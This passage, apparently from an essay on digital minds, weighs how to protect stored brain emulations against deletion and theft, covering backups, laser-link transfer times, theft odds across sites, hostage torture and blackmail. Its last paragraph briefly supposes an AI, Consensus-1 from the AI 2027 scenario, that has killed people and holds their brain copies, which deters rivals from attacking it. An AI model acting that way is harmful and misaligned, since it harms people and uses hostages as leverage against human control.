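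A stored emulation would be much easier to protect. Two hundred hard drives could sit in a cellar without power, and ten such cellars could survive attacks that destroyed most of them. Killing a running copy would then cost its owner some recent memories and a wait for new hardware. If people accepted the copies as themselves, this would weaken a threat to kill them more than any shelter could. Buterin's streaming backups would shorten the memory gap but need a far better connection. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data to Earth by laser at 25 megabits per second from about the average distance of Mars. At that rate, sending a 4-petabyte mind would take

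4 × 10¹⁵ × 8 ÷ (25 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 billion seconds,

or about 40 years.

The trouble is that every extra copy gives a thief another chance. If each of ten sites has an independent 5% chance of being robbed, the chance that somebody steals at least one copy is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With a single site it would be 5%. Storing copies at several sites protects a person against deletion but makes capture more likely, and capture could be worse than deletion. A kidnapper who kills an ordinary hostage has nothing left to threaten, but one who holds a copy could torture it, restore it to its earlier state and start again. According to *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of digital people, torture, thought police and mind control would all be far more effective in a virtual world.

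The victim's family also couldn't be sure that paying would help. Returning an ordinary hostage ends the crime, but a kidnapper could return one copy and secretly keep another. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and it gives the family a good reason to refuse, though the copy might still suffer if they do.

Someone who stole one mind could also copy it to create as many hostages as their hardware could run. *3. Uploading* proposes that all the copies of one person should share one vote, one set of rights and one unit of moral worth. The rule is meant to stop people from gaining power by duplicating themselves, but it would also make blackmail less effective, because a million copies held hostage would count as one person. It is hard to believe, though, that torturing a million minds would be no worse than torturing one, and a government that thought it was worse could still be blackmailed.

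Even after the killing in AI 2027, a rival that cared about people might hesitate to attack Consensus-1, because Consensus-1's computers would hold the only copies of the victims' brains. Encryption could prevent some misuse of stored minds if people controlled the keys, since a thief could not use a mind without decrypting it. But a mind has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the machine at that point can also copy it.
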